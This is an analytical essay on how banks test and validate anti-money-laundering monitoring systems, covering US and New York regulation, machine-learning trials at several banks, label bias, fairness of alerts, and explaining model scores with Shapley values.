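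The secrecy of suspicious activity reports makes monitoring systems hard to benchmark. A bank can compare its credit model with data from credit bureaus, but it may not be able to compare its filing decisions with other banks'. It could instead run a second monitoring system on its own transactions. The Bank Policy Institute objects that this would be expensive, that staff could not review two full sets of alerts, and that the bank would still have to decide which system was "more right" when they disagreed.

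The objection is a good reason not to review everything twice, but a bank could review a random sample of the cases on which the two systems disagree. If the second system found many customers whom the first had missed and investigators would have reported, the bank would have evidence of what the first system misses. This check would rely on investigators' judgment, as the rest of the bank's monitoring does.

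Smaller banks have fewer options because they mostly buy their systems, and some vendors will not disclose how their models work. For such products, the guidance suggests relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Rowe and Strand say that banks do little sensitivity analysis and consider benchmarking unproductive for AML models because each bank's risks are different. A small bank using such a product is therefore left mainly with checking its output.

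### No outcomes to compare with

Outcomes analysis works well when a model's predictions can be compared with what happened. Suppose a trading model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. If the bank exceeds it 15 times, something is clearly wrong with the model. A credit model takes longer to test because the bank must wait for borrowers to repay or default.

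A monitoring system never receives confirmation of whether the activity a bank reported was money laundering, or of which launderers went unflagged. Even the link between an alert and a report is unreliable. The Bank Policy Institute points out that an investigator may open a case because of one rule and file a report for an unrelated reason, such as being unable to identify how two parties are connected. The report then counts as a success for the rule, even though what the rule detected was not the reason for filing.

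In a law for the 2021 fiscal year, Congress tried to improve the supply of information by requiring the Justice Department to report each year on how agencies used banks' reports, including how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. According to GAO's 2022 audit, none of the agencies the department asked provided the required statistics. The department's first report also left out two agencies that did track some uses, because the department had no procedure for following up on its requests.

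Banks could learn which kinds of report are useful by following a random sample of them. They would not need sufficient feedback on every report, which the Bank Policy Institute calls "inconceivable." But even perfect feedback on reports would not cover the activity that banks never reported.

Banks meanwhile use substitute measures. They look for rules that never fire, check whether the distribution of alerts makes sense given their customers, and count how many alerts lead to reports. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, likewise lists alert productivity and the ratio of alerts to reports among the measures in common use. It also describes banks gradually lowering their standard for filing. A lower standard can make a system appear more productive without any change to the system itself. If a system raises 1,000 alerts and staff file 40 reports, filing on 40 weaker cases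 as well would double its apparent productivity.

The guidance did allow for missing outcome data. When a bank lacked the data for back-testing, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked it to pay more attention to the model's limits and tell senior managers about them. If the bank could not complete the necessary validation before using a model, they asked it to document this and add other controls. A bank that followed this advice would record that it did not know its system's true miss rate. If examiners accept such a statement, the guidance suits AML better than the banks' letters suggest.

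### Looking just below the threshold

Below-threshold testing is the main partial substitute for back-testing. To test a rule-based system this way, a bank lowers a threshold in a copy of it and reviews the additional cases. *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a paper by the consultancy Deloitte, describes setting the lower threshold by subtracting a statistically derived amount from the current one. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, recommends moving thresholds in both directions. Raising a threshold shows which alerts the bank would lose and whether any of them mattered.

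For the cash-deposit rule, a test might go as follows:

1. The bank reruns a year of transactions with the lower limit at $6,000 instead of $7,000. This produces 800 additional cases, among them the launderer who guessed the rule and deposits $6,900 at a time.
2. It draws 200 of the 800 at random, and analysts investigate them as they would ordinary alerts.
3. They decide that 10 of the 200, or 5%, deserve a report. The best estimate is then that the old threshold missed about 40 reportable cases, though with a sample of this size the true number could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 70.
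4. The bank compares the 5% with the share of existing alerts just above $7,000 that lead to reports. If that is 6%, the two groups are nearly the same and the threshold separates very little. The bank should lower it or write a better rule.

If the analysts found nothing, the result would be reassuring but not conclusive. If the 800 included ten reportable cases, a random sample of 200 would miss all ten about one time in twenty.

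Testing 60 rules with 200 cases each would require 12,000 investigations, which at half an hour per case would occupy more than three analysts for a year. A bank also has reasons not to want the results, since each missed case requires another report and may lead to a lower threshold that permanently increases the number of alerts. U.S. Bank stopped its tests, and that decision later counted against it in an enforcement case.

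Rowe and Strand describe below-threshold testing as a form of back-testing. That description is generous, because the test compares the system only with the judgment of the bank's own analysts. It also examines only transactions just below the thresholds of existing rules. If launderers use a method that none of the 60 rules addresses, the bank could test every rule thoroughly and still miss their transactions.

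### New York asks directors to sign

New York's Department of Financial Services went further than the federal agencies by requiring testing in a binding rule. Its investigations had found shortcomings in monitoring programs, which it blamed on weak governance and too little accountability among senior managers. The rule, Part 504, took effect in January 2017 and covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters. Federal law had never set out requirements for monitoring programs in such detail, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016).

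The final text, reproduced on the legal site Justia, requires a firm to test its monitoring program from end to end, before and after putting it into use. Where relevant, this includes the data feeds, the logic of each detection scenario and model validation. The firm must document its thresholds and assumptions and keep analysing whether they remain relevant. If it finds anything that needs material improvement, it must record the problem and its plan for fixing it, and the regulator may inspect the record.

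Since April 2018, the New York Department of Financial Services has also required the board or one or more senior officers to certify in writing each year that they have taken all steps necessary to confirm that the program complies, and that to the best of their knowledge it does. The harsher 2015 draft of the department's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* put this duty on the chief compliance officer and mentioned criminal penalties for an incorrect or false certification. The final rule removed the mention of criminal penalties.

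The department also dropped a ban on changing a program to avoid filing reports or to make up for a shortage of staff to review alerts. Firms can be tempted to make such changes because raising a threshold is the cheapest way to clear a backlog. Without the ban, an examiner who suspects such a change must rely on the general requirement that a program be "reasonably designed".

Certification gives senior people a personal reason to ask whether anyone has tested the system, but it does not require them to know how much laundering the system misses. A director can truthfully certify a program that is well documented, tested and staffed but catches only a small part of the laundering at the bank.

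### The agencies' 2021 clarification

Banks kept asking the federal agencies how the 2011 guidance applied to AML systems. The agencies replied on 9 April 2021 with the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems*. They stressed that the 2011 guidance lacked the force of law and was not a set of testing procedures. They did not require banks to classify any particular AML system as a model, and each bank could decide for itself after considering the relevant information. Banks could make minor changes without revalidating, or revalidate only the part they had changed, and they did not have to repeat the same test to meet different requirements.

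The agencies also acknowledged that AML models differ from others. Most are designed to favor coverage over efficiency, so a bank may accept more alerts to miss less suspicious activity. Criminals change their methods, so banks may need to adjust their models quickly. Validators may have to use other techniques because of "the lack of information about realized outcomes".

The statement gave two examples of tools that are probably not models: a simple report that flags transactions on a single factor, such as their value, and a system that adds up cash transactions for the reports banks must file above $10,000. Most of the disputed systems fall outside both examples. Even the cash-deposit rule combines amount, frequency and time, and a bank with 60 such rules could reasonably have classed its system either way.

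Whether a bank called its monitoring system a model or a tool mattered less than the argument over the label suggested. In either case, the agencies described it as prudent to test the thresholds periodically and have someone independent validate the method and its effectiveness. They said that this created no new expectations, but it gave banks little reason to think they could avoid validation by calling a model a tool.

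Ten years after the model risk guidance was issued, the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA and FinCEN published a *Request for Information and Comment* with twelve questions. They asked about reports that validation was delaying improvements and discouraging innovation. They also asked how banks carried out one of the guidance's three tests, comparing their systems' results with actual outcomes, "given that law enforcement outcomes are often unknown".

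### What the banks answered

The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute both replied in June 2021. Some of the institute's members said examiners had told them to apply the guidance to AML tools "to the letter". In their experience, examiners often treated the guidance as binding, which helps explain why the agencies had said it was not.

There was little agreement on what counted as a model. Several of the institute's members classed all or almost all of their AML tools as models, while others classed far fewer. Rowe and Strand report that bankers saw almost no consistency among supervisors either, and sometimes got conflicting answers from model specialists and AML examiners at the same agency. At one bank, examiners decided that the software for matching names against sanctions lists was a model but the customer risk score was not. A plain reading of the definition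 would suggest the reverse, because a score is much closer to a quantitative estimate than a name match is.

In the most worrying complaint, several bankers told the association that when they were unsure whether a change was material, and were under pressure from supervisors, they deliberately delayed or abandoned it to avoid the wait. The Bank Policy Institute adds that banks found it hard to switch off rules that had led to very few reports, because they feared someone would later find a case the old rule would have caught. If this was common, a process meant to keep models sound also kept bad rules in use. But one regional bank said its validators handled new scenarios in an acceptable time, so the delays may have been due as much to how a bank organised the work as to the guidance.

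Bankers also complained of "checkers checking checkers", because AML systems already undergo compliance reviews and audits. According to Rowe and Strand, none of the bankers found an example of the additional model review detecting a problem or improving risk management.

This claim is serious, but it comes from a lobby group's letter, not a systematic study. The letter doesn't state how many bankers the group asked or whether they included the validators. Compliance staff may not be the best judges of the people who review their systems. The banks also argue that nobody can measure how much laundering a system misses. If so, nobody can show that validation left the amount unchanged. The letters are better evidence that validation caused cost and confusion, which bankers experience directly, than that it had no benefit.

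The association wanted to keep the guidance. Rowe and Strand write that it had "worked well for 10 years" and needed no revision, and that both model specialists and compliance staff valued it. They asked for examples of what counted as a model or a material change, and for banks' own judgment to carry the most weight. Providing examples would have required little of the agencies. Deferring to banks is riskier, because a bank saves money if it concludes that nothing needs validation.

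The Bank Policy Institute wanted banks to be allowed to start using a tool, perhaps as a pilot, and validate it after gaining some experience with it. Examiners often wanted validation first. According to Rowe and Strand, they required banks to run a new system alongside the old one for six to twelve months or longer, while the institute preferred testing new systems on historical data. A historical test is quicker and counts alerts just as well. But when the new system flags customers the old one ignored, the files contain no investigation to compare with, so analysts have to review those customers with either method.

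The institute conceded that the guidance suited some AML tools better than others, particularly those whose alerts depend on complex statistics. At the time, some of its members were beginning to explore machine learning trained on past decisions. A score learned from data is a quantitative estimate under any reading of the definition of a model, so a bank could hardly argue that it was only a rule.

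## Machine-learning trials and what they showed about false positives, 2018 to 2025

Banks hesitated over machine learning partly because of validation, but also because a trial might find launderers whom the old system had missed. The bank would then hold written evidence that its monitoring was inadequate, and examiners could ask to see it.

The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, NCUA and FinCEN addressed this worry on 3 December 2018 in their *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. They promised not to criticise a bank merely for running a pilot, even an unsuccessful one. If the pilot exposed gaps in the bank's existing program, they would not necessarily take action. For example, if an AI-based system picked up suspicious activity that the existing process would have missed, the agencies would not automatically assume that the existing process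 was deficient.

The words "necessarily" and "automatically" in the statement left examiners a good deal of discretion. During a pilot, a bank still had to meet its ordinary obligations, including reporting any suspicious activity the new system found. The agencies left managers to judge when a new method was mature enough to replace an old one, and did not specify what evidence would justify the change. The statement therefore made it fairly safe for a bank to experiment, but gave it little protection if it then switched off its rules and missed a case. In March 2024 the New York City Bar Association still described the agencies' support as cautious.

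Singapore and Hong Kong were more active. In November 2018 a Singapore partnership of banks, police and the Monetary Authority published a paper on how banks could use data analytics against money laundering. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority published case studies of banks' projects in 2021 and started workshops for banks to try network analysis. In September 2024 it asked banks to study whether AI could improve their monitoring. By then a Hong Kong bank without a project could expect to have to explain why, whereas American regulators had only promised in their statement not to punish banks that tried.

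### Three uses for a model

The most cautious use is triage, in which the rules stay in place and a model scores the alerts they raise. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that began such a project in 2018. The bank runs its transactions through 70 to 100 rule-based scenarios and uses a random forest to score the alerts from some of the simpler ones. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data.

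The bank tested two ways of using the score. In one, the system automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team checked the closed ones. In the other, planners used the score only to decide which alerts to review first. Prioritizing alerts gets urgent cases to investigators sooner without discarding any, but it saves no work if staff still review every alert. Closing alerts automatically saves work but misses some cases. Neither method can find launderers whom the rules never flagged.

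A bank can also let a model raise the alerts itself. A bank with enough past cases will usually train a supervised model, which learns from labelled cases. Many of the published trials use gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might separate customers with many cash deposits from the rest, and a later one might pick out those who also send the money abroad within a day.

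Without labels, a bank can look for anomalies. One common method, the isolation forest, keeps splitting customers into groups at random values of random features until each customer is alone in a group. An unusual customer tends to end up alone after only a few splits and gets a high anomaly score. This can reveal new methods of laundering. But people do unusual things for many reasons, and the Dutch Banking Association acknowledges that such models generally produce more false positives than supervised ones. It suggests that banks periodically change the features and review the anomalies they find.

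The Dutch banks also have to choose between one general model and several small ones that each detect a single kind of laundering. With separate models, a bank can set a different threshold for each kind and rebuild one model without changing the others. But separately trained models have difficulty capturing combinations of risks, and capturing those combinations is a major reason to use machine learning.

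There is limited evidence that criminals learn banks' alert thresholds, a common argument for replacing rules. *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) presents a statistical test for whether launderers know a bank's thresholds, and the test found no sign of it in real data. One null result can't rule out that some launderers know them, but the better argument for machine learning is that each rule uses too few variables at once.

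The third use is to search for networks of accounts. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Data-driven effort strengthens the fight against money laundering* describes a pattern that individual monitoring misses. A payer at one bank sends money to many people at another, who withdraw it in cash. The first bank can't see the withdrawals, and the second can't see that the money came from one payer. A network model treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, then searches for suspicious patterns, such as money passing through several accounts and returning to where it started.

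*Network Embedding Analysis for Anti-Money Laundering Detection* (2025) applies this idea to anonymised data from the Dutch bank Rabobank, covering over a million accounts. The method starts with circular payment chains that an earlier search had marked as suspicious. An algorithm called node2vec then takes many random walks along the payment links and gives each account a list of numbers, so that accounts that often appear on the same walks get similar lists. The resulting measure of how the accounts in a chain relate to each other helps refine the original list of suspects.

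### What the labels teach a model

Supervised models inherit their teachers' habits. For a customer with features *x*, a model trained on past reports estimates the chance of a report, which is

P(report | *x*) = P(crime | *x*) × P(report | crime, *x*) + P(innocent | *x*) × P(report | innocent, *x*).

Only the first factor concerns crime. The second term grows when staff file defensively.

Suppose 1% of a bank's cash-heavy shops launder money. Analysts report half of the launderers and, to be safe, 20% of the innocent shops, so they report about 20% of all shops. Among small trading companies, 10% launder money, but their schemes are harder to recognise. Analysts report 20% of the launderers and 2% of the rest, or about 4% of all companies. A model that learned these reporting habits perfectly would score the shops about five times as high as the companies, although the companies are ten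 times as likely to launder money.

The old rules' blind spots carry over too, because laundering that no rule flagged is labelled as normal in the training data. Some models also treat a customer's earlier alerts as a sign of risk, so a person once flagged by a bad rule continues to be rated as slightly riskier.

Experience may not make the labels much better. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, cite research in which experienced professionals judged laundering risk no better than novices, as measured against court outcomes. They also warn that the number of investigated cases depends on staffing, regulatory pressure and what investigators are looking for at the time. A model can therefore learn to recognise periods when more cases were investigated rather than suspicious customers.

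In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020), Jullum, Løland and colleagues defend the use of reports as labels. They argue that a bank's task under Norwegian law is to identify suspicious transactions, and that whether a court later convicts anyone is in principle not its concern. They are right about the bank's legal duty, and using reports as labels makes the model's results measurable. But a trial judged this way can succeed completely without showing that the bank catches more criminals.

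Researchers can avoid the problem by using artificial data. Östman, Callisen and colleagues, many of them staff at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, built software that generates transactions with known launderers among them (*AMLgentex*, 2025). It can simulate uncertain labels, strategic criminals and a bank's limited view of the payment network. Researchers can then count every missed case, but only for the kinds of laundering that were simulated.

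### One Norwegian model at two thresholds

Jullum and colleagues tested their model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They trained it on 28,167 transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 from the following six months. About half of the test transactions were ordinary ones drawn at random. The bank's rules had flagged the other 2,557, and staff had reported 147 of those.

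The model used gradient boosting and about 1,100 variables, which covered the two parties' backgrounds, their transactions over the previous two months and the outcomes of earlier alerts. Leaving dismissed alerts out of the training data, which the researchers call a common practice, lowered the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen reported transaction above a randomly chosen dismissed alert from about 82% to 71%. Random scoring would give 50%. Banks that discard their records of dismissed alerts therefore lose valuable training data.

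Moving the threshold shows what a bank gives up for a shorter queue. The model's published rates imply roughly these numbers for the test set:

| | Transactions reviewed | Reported cases found | Reported cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's rules | 2,557 | 147 | none known |
| Model set to find 95% | 1,565 | 140 | 7 |
| Model set to find 80% | 1,008 | 118 | 29 |

At the lower threshold, the bank saves 992 reviews and misses seven cases, or about 140 saved reviews for each miss. Raising the threshold saves another 557 reviews but misses another 22 cases, or about 25 saved reviews for each additional miss. The researchers report the savings as 36% and 51% because they compare the model with 95% and 80% of the rules' workload instead of all of it.

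Whether seven missed cases are acceptable depends on what they were. Missing seven weak reports about small sums would be reasonable if it avoided almost a thousand reviews, but missing one terrorist financier might not be. The model's score isn't enough to decide this, because it estimates how likely a case is to lead to a report, not how much harm the activity would do.

The rules' record of missing no reported cases in the table is also an artefact of the data, because every reported case began as a rule alert. Some of the transactions treated as ordinary may have been criminal, but if the model gave one of these a high score, the test counted it as a wasted review.

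Jullum and colleagues expected slightly better results in real use, where a larger share of transactions would be ordinary and easy to tell apart from suspicious ones. That is reasonable if the model only scores alerts, and the test is good evidence for that use. The expectation is much less certain if the model replaces the rules, and the test is weak evidence for that use because a low error rate would barely show in it. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary transaction in 1,000, it would make only two or three errors among the test's 2,410 ordinary transactions, but a bank with a million transactions a day would get 1,000 extra alerts every day.

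### Results from other banks

About 5% of the alarms at a large Danish bank in 2019 led to a report that year, according to Danmarks Nationalbank, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) puts the share of false alarms as high as 98%. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes a triage model, tested on a real bank's data, that removed 80% of false positives and kept over 90% of true ones. With the same result, a bank with 1,000 alerts and a 5% reporting rate would have 760 fewer false alerts to review and would miss at most five reports. That is at least 150 reviews saved for each missed report, about the same as at the Norwegian bank's lower threshold. Still, only about one in five of the remaining alerts would lead to a report.

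In *Qualifying and raising anti-money laundering alarms with deep learning*, Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) applied neural networks to data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank, both to sort existing alarms and to raise new ones.

The best-known commercial figures come from HSBC and Google. When Google launched its anti-money-laundering product in June 2023, the companies claimed that HSBC had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity while cutting alerts by more than 60%. By these figures, an alert had become at least five times as likely to be right. These are marketing claims, and outsiders can't judge them without the underlying counts and a definition of "confirmed", since a lower standard for filing reports would also increase the amount of confirmed activity.

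*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a gradient-boosting model in live use that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and quickly pass them on. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. If analysts reviewed every alert, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, and false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. The paper reports a gain of 60% over the bank's existing reviews, so other checks would probably have caught some of these customers anyway.

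This is one of the strongest results so far, partly because money mules are an unusually favourable target. Fraud victims complain, and some of the training labels came from police orders to seize the money, which are better evidence of crime than an analyst's suspicion. But the features included the number of police orders a customer had already received. If those overlap with the seizure orders, some of the model's measured success comes from identifying people the police had already found.

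The OCBC team also compared a new system with an old one over different periods, and the analysts who confirmed the alerts could see the model's explanation for each. A persuasive explanation may make an analyst quicker to agree that a customer looks guilty. A fairer test would mix in alerts from the old rules and hide which system had raised each one. The yield figure also doesn't show how many mules scored too low to be investigated. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100.

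Goldar, Sandve and Jullum used data from the Norwegian insurer Fremtind. A criminal might launder money through an insurer by insuring stolen property, reporting it damaged and collecting the payout. The researchers wanted a label with a more tangible result, so they counted a claim as laundering only if Fremtind had refused to pay it and reported the customer. Tipping-off rules prevent an insurer from refusing a claim on suspicion of laundering alone, so all these claims also involved suspected fraud. A correct alert could therefore stop a payment, whatever the police later did with the report.

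Only 148 of about 2.5 million claims between 2020 and 2025 met this definition. The researchers added 1,582 fraud cases and 1,800 unresolved fraud investigations to the training data, which substantially improved laundering detection. They measured performance by averaging the share of all laundering cases found in the top-ranked 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, giving the 4% figure double weight. By this measure, the best model caught nearly two-thirds of the cases, compared with about 4% for random selection. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few cases, spread over several test periods. Still, training on labelled cases of a more common and better-documented crime looks promising for banks too.

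Despite these results, *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, describes replacing rules with machine learning as "still more of an aspiration than a current reality".

### Looking across several banks

Network methods should gain most from pooled data, but legal restrictions usually prevent banks from sharing customers' transactions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, therefore used artificial data for two projects.

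Project Aurora, which published its results in 2023, compared monitoring by separate banks with monitoring across a country and across borders. Models that analyzed relationships between accounts in pooled data detected up to three times as many complex schemes as rules applied bank by bank, with up to 80% fewer false positives. The comparison changed both the method and the available data, so it does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

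Project Hertha, run with the Bank of England, came closer to isolating the value of a wider view. The operator of a payment system sees more of the network than any bank but knows less about each customer. Hertha's team simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions to measure how much the operator could add to what banks find on their own. In 2025 the team reported that the operator's contribution led to 12% more illicit accounts being found, and 26% more when the criminals' behaviour was new to the models. These gains are useful but much smaller than Aurora's headline suggested.

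### When a dark market closed

Criminals change their methods, so a model that did well last year may fail without warning. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2019) showed how abruptly this can happen, using data from the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic. The data set has 203,769 bitcoin transactions in 49 periods of about two weeks each. Elliptic had labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit, because they came from scams, ransomware and the like, and 42,019 as lawful, leaving the rest unlabelled.

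The researchers trained their models on the first 34 periods and tested them on the last 15. A random forest did best, beating a neural network designed for graphs. It found 67% of the illicit transactions, and 96% of the transactions it flagged were illicit. In period 43 a large dark market, a website for illegal trade, shut down. From then on every model performed badly, including a random forest that the researchers retrained after each period with the correct labels. A bank could not retrain that quickly, because it would have to wait months for its labels.

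Banks watch for such changes partly through their input data. The Dutch banks mention the population stability index, which sorts customers into groups by some feature and adds up, over all groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

If the share of customers who deposit cash every week doubles from 10% to 20%, the index is about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 counts as stable. A change in the behaviour of a few hundred launderers among a million customers would barely change the index. The index works well for detecting a broken data feed or a general shift in how people pay, but a bank needs new investigations to notice that criminals have changed their behaviour.

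### The customers behind the false alarms

Most false positives do not harm the customer, because an analyst closes the alert and the customer never hears of it. They do harm the customer when the bank asks intrusive questions, holds up a payment or closes the account. UK firms closed about 45,000 accounts in the year to March 2017 and more than 343,000 in the year to March 2022, according to figures the Financial Conduct Authority released in 2023. Some of those customers were certainly criminals, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many were not. Banks also close accounts for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

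The burden of false positives probably doesn't fall evenly. In a 2023 survey by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, a research organisation that studies American Muslims, 27% of Muslims reported difficulties with banks, compared with 12% of the general public. The survey can't separate the effect of monitoring software from that of staff decisions or sanctions rules, but the gap is large enough to justify checking the software.

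*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) explains how a system can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. International guidance treats new accounts and foreign customers as signs of higher risk. International students usually have new accounts and receive money from abroad, so they match several indicators at once for innocent reasons.

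To measure the problem, the researchers propose that a bank first estimate how much more often its model would flag customers if they came from country A instead of country B, then divide that difference into two parts. The indirect part arises because customers from the two countries use their accounts differently, which a bank may be able to defend. The direct part remains when behaviour is the same, and the researchers regard it as generally unacceptable. If a model flagged 3% of customers from A and 1% from B, and would still flag 2% of A's customers if they behaved like B's, half of the gap would be direct.

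Detection improved when the team added countries and account behaviour to about five million artificial transactions. The models that gained most in accuracy also tended to show the largest unfair effects. The team had to guess countries from bank names and currencies, so the sizes of the effects can't be applied to any real bank. But the choice of whether to use such data does arise in practice, since the Norwegian model described above used customers' nationality, sex and age group.

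A fall in total false positives can hide a rise in one group's share of them. If a bank cuts its false alerts from 1,000 to 400, but those concerning foreign customers fall only from 300 to 240, their share doubles from 30% to 60%. The Dutch Banking Association recommends comparing false-positive rates between groups and accepts that a bank may set different thresholds for them. Both steps require the bank to know which group each customer belongs to, but data protection law restricts its use of the most sensitive information.

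### Evidence that fewer alerts did not mean more missed crime

The 2018 statement set no maximum for missed cases, and bankers' accounts suggest that US examiners mostly relied on long parallel runs of the old and new systems. A parallel run shows which of the old system's reports the new one would have missed, but not what both systems miss. It also encourages banks to copy the old system's output, including its defensive reports.

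The Dutch Banking Association rejects what it calls a "no SAR left behind" standard. It thinks a new system should show a net improvement, such as more reports in total or fewer false positives, even if it misses some cases the old one caught. This is sensible, since a bank that finds 120 good cases instead of 100 has improved even if 15 of the original 100 are missing. But counting reports rewards a bank for filing weaker ones. The association also says the bank should work out which crimes the missed cases involve and make sure that no single kind dominates. This condition is more useful, because a model that misses a few cases of every kind is less worrying than one that misses all the human trafficking.

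The Dutch central bank lists AI-based monitoring among its good practices. The banks there say that staff randomly check alerts that models close automatically. How much these checks prove depends on how many alerts staff review. If analysts fully investigate 600 randomly chosen closed alerts and find nothing to report, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of closed alerts deserved a report. With 10,000 closed alerts, the bank could still have missed up to 50 reports. To lower that limit to ten, analysts would have to investigate about 3,000 alerts and again find nothing.

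Sampling takes a lot of work, but a large bank could do it, and it would save many more reviews than it required. It also partly fixes the label problem, because the sampled alerts add decisions on cases that would otherwise be missing from the training data. A bank that has replaced its rules altogether has no such pool to sample, because the launderers it misses are scattered among all its customers.

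## Demands for explainable models and the Dutch court case over bunq, 2018 to 2026

A bank can estimate how often its model is wrong by investigating a sample of closed alerts, but this won't show why the model gave one customer a high score and another a low one. From about 2018, financial authorities increasingly expected banks to explain such differences too, a requirement they called explainability.

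*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ideas that often go by the same name. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings, and explainable if a person can give reasons for its output. A short decision tree is both. A gradient-boosting model made of hundreds of trees is too large to follow, so the bank has to apply a second technique afterwards to explain its output. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors.

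### Who the explanation is for

An investigator who receives the car-wash alert needs to know where to look, which a score of 64 out of 100 doesn't show. Learning that four cash deposits just under $10,000 and quick transfers abroad raised the score is much more useful, because the investigator can check both in the account. An imperfect explanation of the model may still be good enough here, because the decision to report will depend on what the investigator finds. The danger is that the investigator will check only what the explanation mentions.

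The validator has to judge the whole model rather than a single alert. If the model relies heavily on the branch where a customer opened the account, the validator will want to know whether that branch has riskier customers or just had a more diligent investigator. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "global explainability" for explaining the model as a whole and "local explainability" for explaining one output.

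Supervisors often review a bank's decisions months or years later, so they need a record that shows an outsider why the bank chose the model, who set the threshold and why staff closed particular alerts. A breakdown of every score is of little use for this if nobody wrote down what the bank did with the score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Swiss supervisor FINMA examined explainability more closely where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself.

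Customers want a reason they can contest. In lending, a counterfactual explanation works well. For instance, a bank can tell an applicant that it would have granted the mortgage if their debts had been 15% lower. The equivalent in anti-money-laundering work would be to tell the owner of the car wash that deposits of $6,900 would not have raised an alert. This would be useful to an honest customer but even more useful to a launderer, who would learn how to avoid an alert. The secrecy of suspicion reports further limits what a bank can explain.

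Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences. A bank could therefore meet them with a technical file that neither an investigator nor a customer could use.

### Dividing a score among its causes

The best-known technique for explaining a single score uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee adapted the idea into SHAP, a general method for machine learning that treats a customer's features as the participants and the score as the proceeds.

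The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not include *i*. Here *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average score the model would give if it knew only the features in *S* and the bank filled in the others from a comparison group of customers. The formula looks worse than it is. It adds the features one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when *i* joins, and takes the average.

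Suppose the model uses only three features of the car-wash company: its deposits just under the limit, quick transfers abroad and regular tax payments. The scores might be as follows.

| Features the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Deposits | 22 |
| Transfers | 16 |
| Taxes | 4 |
| Deposits and transfers | 70 |
| Deposits and taxes | 16 |
| Transfers and taxes | 10 |
| All three | 64 |

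Three features can join in six orders. In three of these, the deposits join before the transfers and add 12 points. In the other three, they join after the transfers and add 54, because the model scores the combination much higher than either part alone. The deposits' average contribution is therefore 33 points. The same calculation gives 27 points for the transfers, and the taxes subtract 6 in every order. Added to the average customer's 10 points, these contributions equal the company's score exactly: 10 + 33 + 27 − 6 = 64.

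This property makes the method appeal to people who have to document decisions, since no part of the score goes unexplained. But the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features make more than a million sets, and the Norwegian model described earlier had about 1,100 variables. In practice the software estimates the values from a sample of sets, or uses a shortcut that works for decision trees. Staff then usually see only the few largest contributions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so a complete list would not help staff much.

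### Same customer, different explanations

The table shows that the company would have scored 16 without the transfers. A reader of this breakdown might instead subtract the transfers' 27 points from 64 and get 37. Shapley values divide the effect of a combination among its parts, so they don't show what the score would be if one part were removed. With an alert threshold of 30, the reader would wrongly conclude that the deposits alone were enough to trigger the alert.

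The values also depend on the comparison group. Suppose the bank compares the company with other cash businesses, all of which also make deposits just under the limit. The starting score is then 22 instead of 10. The deposits now contribute nothing, the transfers contribute 48 and the taxes still take off 6, which again gives 64. The main reason for the score has changed from the deposits to the transfers, although the model, the customer and the method are the same. Both explanations are correct, but the investigator probably needs the second, which shows why the company stands out among businesses of its kind rather than among all customers.

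Other techniques may give different answers again. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the customer, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results. A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change that would bring the score below the threshold, which in the example could be a change to either the deposits or the transfers. These methods address different questions, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But there is no accepted measure of which explanation is correct or complete. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and that a false explanation can look plausible. They cite experiments in which researchers manipulated models so that standard techniques gave misleading reasons.

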